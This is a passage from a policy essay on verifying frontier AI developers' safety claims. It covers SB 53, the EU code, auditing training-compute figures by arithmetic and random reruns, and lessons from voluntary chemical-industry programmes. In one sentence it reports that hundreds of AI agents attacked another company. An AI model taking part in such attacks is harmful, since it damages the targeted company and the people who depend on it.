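The European code has had an effect in California, however. METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks that draws mainly on the code's safety chapter, and the headings of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follow much the same order as the template's. The framework also covers the same four risks that the code specifies. OpenAI seems to have written one document for both Europe and California. If so, the Midas Project's September complaint is a request for California to enforce a promise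 shaped by the European code.

### How an outsider could check a claim about training

None of these laws helps much if a company publishes a false figure and nobody can tell. The easiest check is arithmetic. DeepSeek said that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, and the size of the model and its data imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its chips can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format, so 2.8 million hours would allow 10²⁵ FLOP:

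2.8 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁵

DeepSeek's claimed training run needed a third of the maximum computation its chips could perform. DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format, which doubles the maximum and lowers the share to a sixth. Both shares are believable because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A claim that needed 150% of the maximum would be false. But this check only catches companies that lie carelessly, and it can't reveal experiments that a company left out.

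A stronger method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records the data used between each pair. It also gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of every copy, so that any later change can be detected. The auditor picks some intervals at random, reruns the training from the copy at the start of each, and checks that the result closely matches the next copy. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) combines this idea with chips that log fingerprints of the weights they hold, so that inspectors could detect undeclared training runs.

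Random checks are efficient. If a share *f* of the intervals is false and the auditor tests *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

An auditor can check a developer's account of a training run by rerunning randomly chosen intervals and comparing the results with the developer's records. If 5% of the intervals were reported falsely, 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor needs the training data, the weights and suitable chips, so the checks have to take place under a confidentiality agreement or inside the company. Because chips round numbers slightly differently, even an honestly reported interval won't match exactly, and the auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

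The database of computing jobs that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 would need two kinds of audit. The first would check that the database is complete. The chip-hours it records should equal the number of chips the company controls multiplied by the hours they ran, with electricity bills and rental contracts as a cross-check. The second would check that jobs are labelled honestly. Suppose a company disguises 6% of its compute, and an auditor inspects 100 jobs, sampled so that bigger jobs are more likely to be chosen. The chance of drawing at least one disguised job is 99.8%, but if the auditor recognises only one disguised job in ten, the chance of catching the company falls to 45%. Drawing a fair sample is therefore easier than telling a training experiment from the ordinary work of serving customers, which takes people who know the company's systems well.

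Evaluators placed inside a company, as Anthropic has promised, could acquire that knowledge. The value of this arrangement depends above all on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish unfavorable conclusions without the company's permission. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and moves them between sites so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Those inspectors work for the regulator, whereas an AI developer can decline to invite an evaluator back.

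California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. The EU code calls for independent evaluation of most models with systemic risk, though a developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is no riskier than one already assessed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own practices and government check the results, and concludes that California still needs to strengthen the system of evaluators who would do the checking. The auditors due under the Joint Commitment by 31 December might help, but they aren't required to publish their findings.

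### What happened in the chemical industry

AI developers' commitments are too recent to show whether voluntary programmes change behaviour, but the chemical industry has a longer record. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies drew up a code of conduct called Responsible Care. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989. For years, the association did not require outside audits and had no effective penalty for members that ignored the code.

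King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They measured each plant's toxic emissions against the norm for its size and type. Firms with higher emissions for their size were more likely to be members. The whole industry became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because weak performers can benefit from the group's reputation without doing what the programme requires.

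The finding doesn't prove that joining slowed anyone down, because members differed from other firms in ways the researchers may not have captured. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later compared members' plants with similar plants at non-member firms and found that membership raised pollution, but in a companion study they found that members had fewer accidents. Firms notice and pay for their own accidents, whereas slightly higher emissions are neither visible nor costly to them. AI developers may likewise neglect promises that mainly protect others while keeping those that protect themselves.

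Under its 33/50 programme, launched in 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and releases reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that the programme had reduced releases by participating chemical firms.

Other researchers were less convinced that the programme caused the fall, part of which came between 1988 and 1991, before the programme existed. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) noted that two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer and that the law already required companies to phase them out. Without those two, most of the apparent benefit disappeared. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) likewise attributed the decline largely to a trend already under way. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI by crediting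 a pledge for frameworks that companies had already published or for system cards that a law now requires.

Researchers could settle such questions about the voluntary promises only because another law, passed in 1986, required every large plant to report its toxic releases each year. The reporting covered members and non-members alike, and began before either programme. AI has no equivalent. The closest is the transparency index, whose questions change between editions and which depends on what companies choose to disclose. A legal duty to report a few basic figures, such as training compute, would make voluntary commitments easier to judge, which would be useful even to people who prefer voluntary rules for everything else.

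### Would compulsory disclosure be any better?

Opponents of mandates argue that a legal duty encourages companies to do only what the law literally requires. SB 53's seven-item report makes this easy to do. Once a company has a legal minimum, its lawyers may treat anything beyond it as a risk, because an extra statement could turn out to be misleading and the state can enforce any extra promise in a framework. OpenAI has two frameworks, one for regulators and another that it calls its foundation, which suggests that the worry has some basis.

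A statute can also lock in a poor standard, whereas a developer can change a voluntary policy within hours. Legislators in 2025 defined a dangerous incident as one with deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Ten months after they passed the law, hundreds of AI agents attacked another company without meeting that definition. The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could also become outdated if better methods make smaller models dangerous.

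Developers can change voluntary commitments quickly, and they have used that speed both to weaken promises and to add reporting duties. Laws can also include procedures for updating them. California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions in the state's law every year from 2027, and New York's new office can make rules. The gap over Hugging Face came from a narrow definition of an incident, which is a reason to amend the definition, as OpenAI itself concluded.

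The objection that disclosure rules lead to box-ticking is weaker when a rule requires a number. A company can write ten pages about its "approach" to risk without committing to anything, but its entry for training compute can only be right, wrong or blank. Even minimal compliance would give outsiders a figure they don't have for most leading models. The objection is stronger against requirements to describe processes, which make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the code's safety chapter.

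Mandates also remove much of the disadvantage a developer faces when it publishes and its competitors don't, provided the mandates also cover those competitors. American state laws may be hard to enforce against a Chinese company that releases weights for anyone to download, and competition from such companies is the best commercial argument for keeping the required disclosures narrow.

Congress could replace the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and a blueprint in which OpenAI proposed writing state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law. Members have since put forward other bills, but none had passed by early December 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if Congress overrode the state laws without adopting their requirements, a developer's safety framework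 would become voluntary again, enforceable only if someone could show that it had misled customers or investors.
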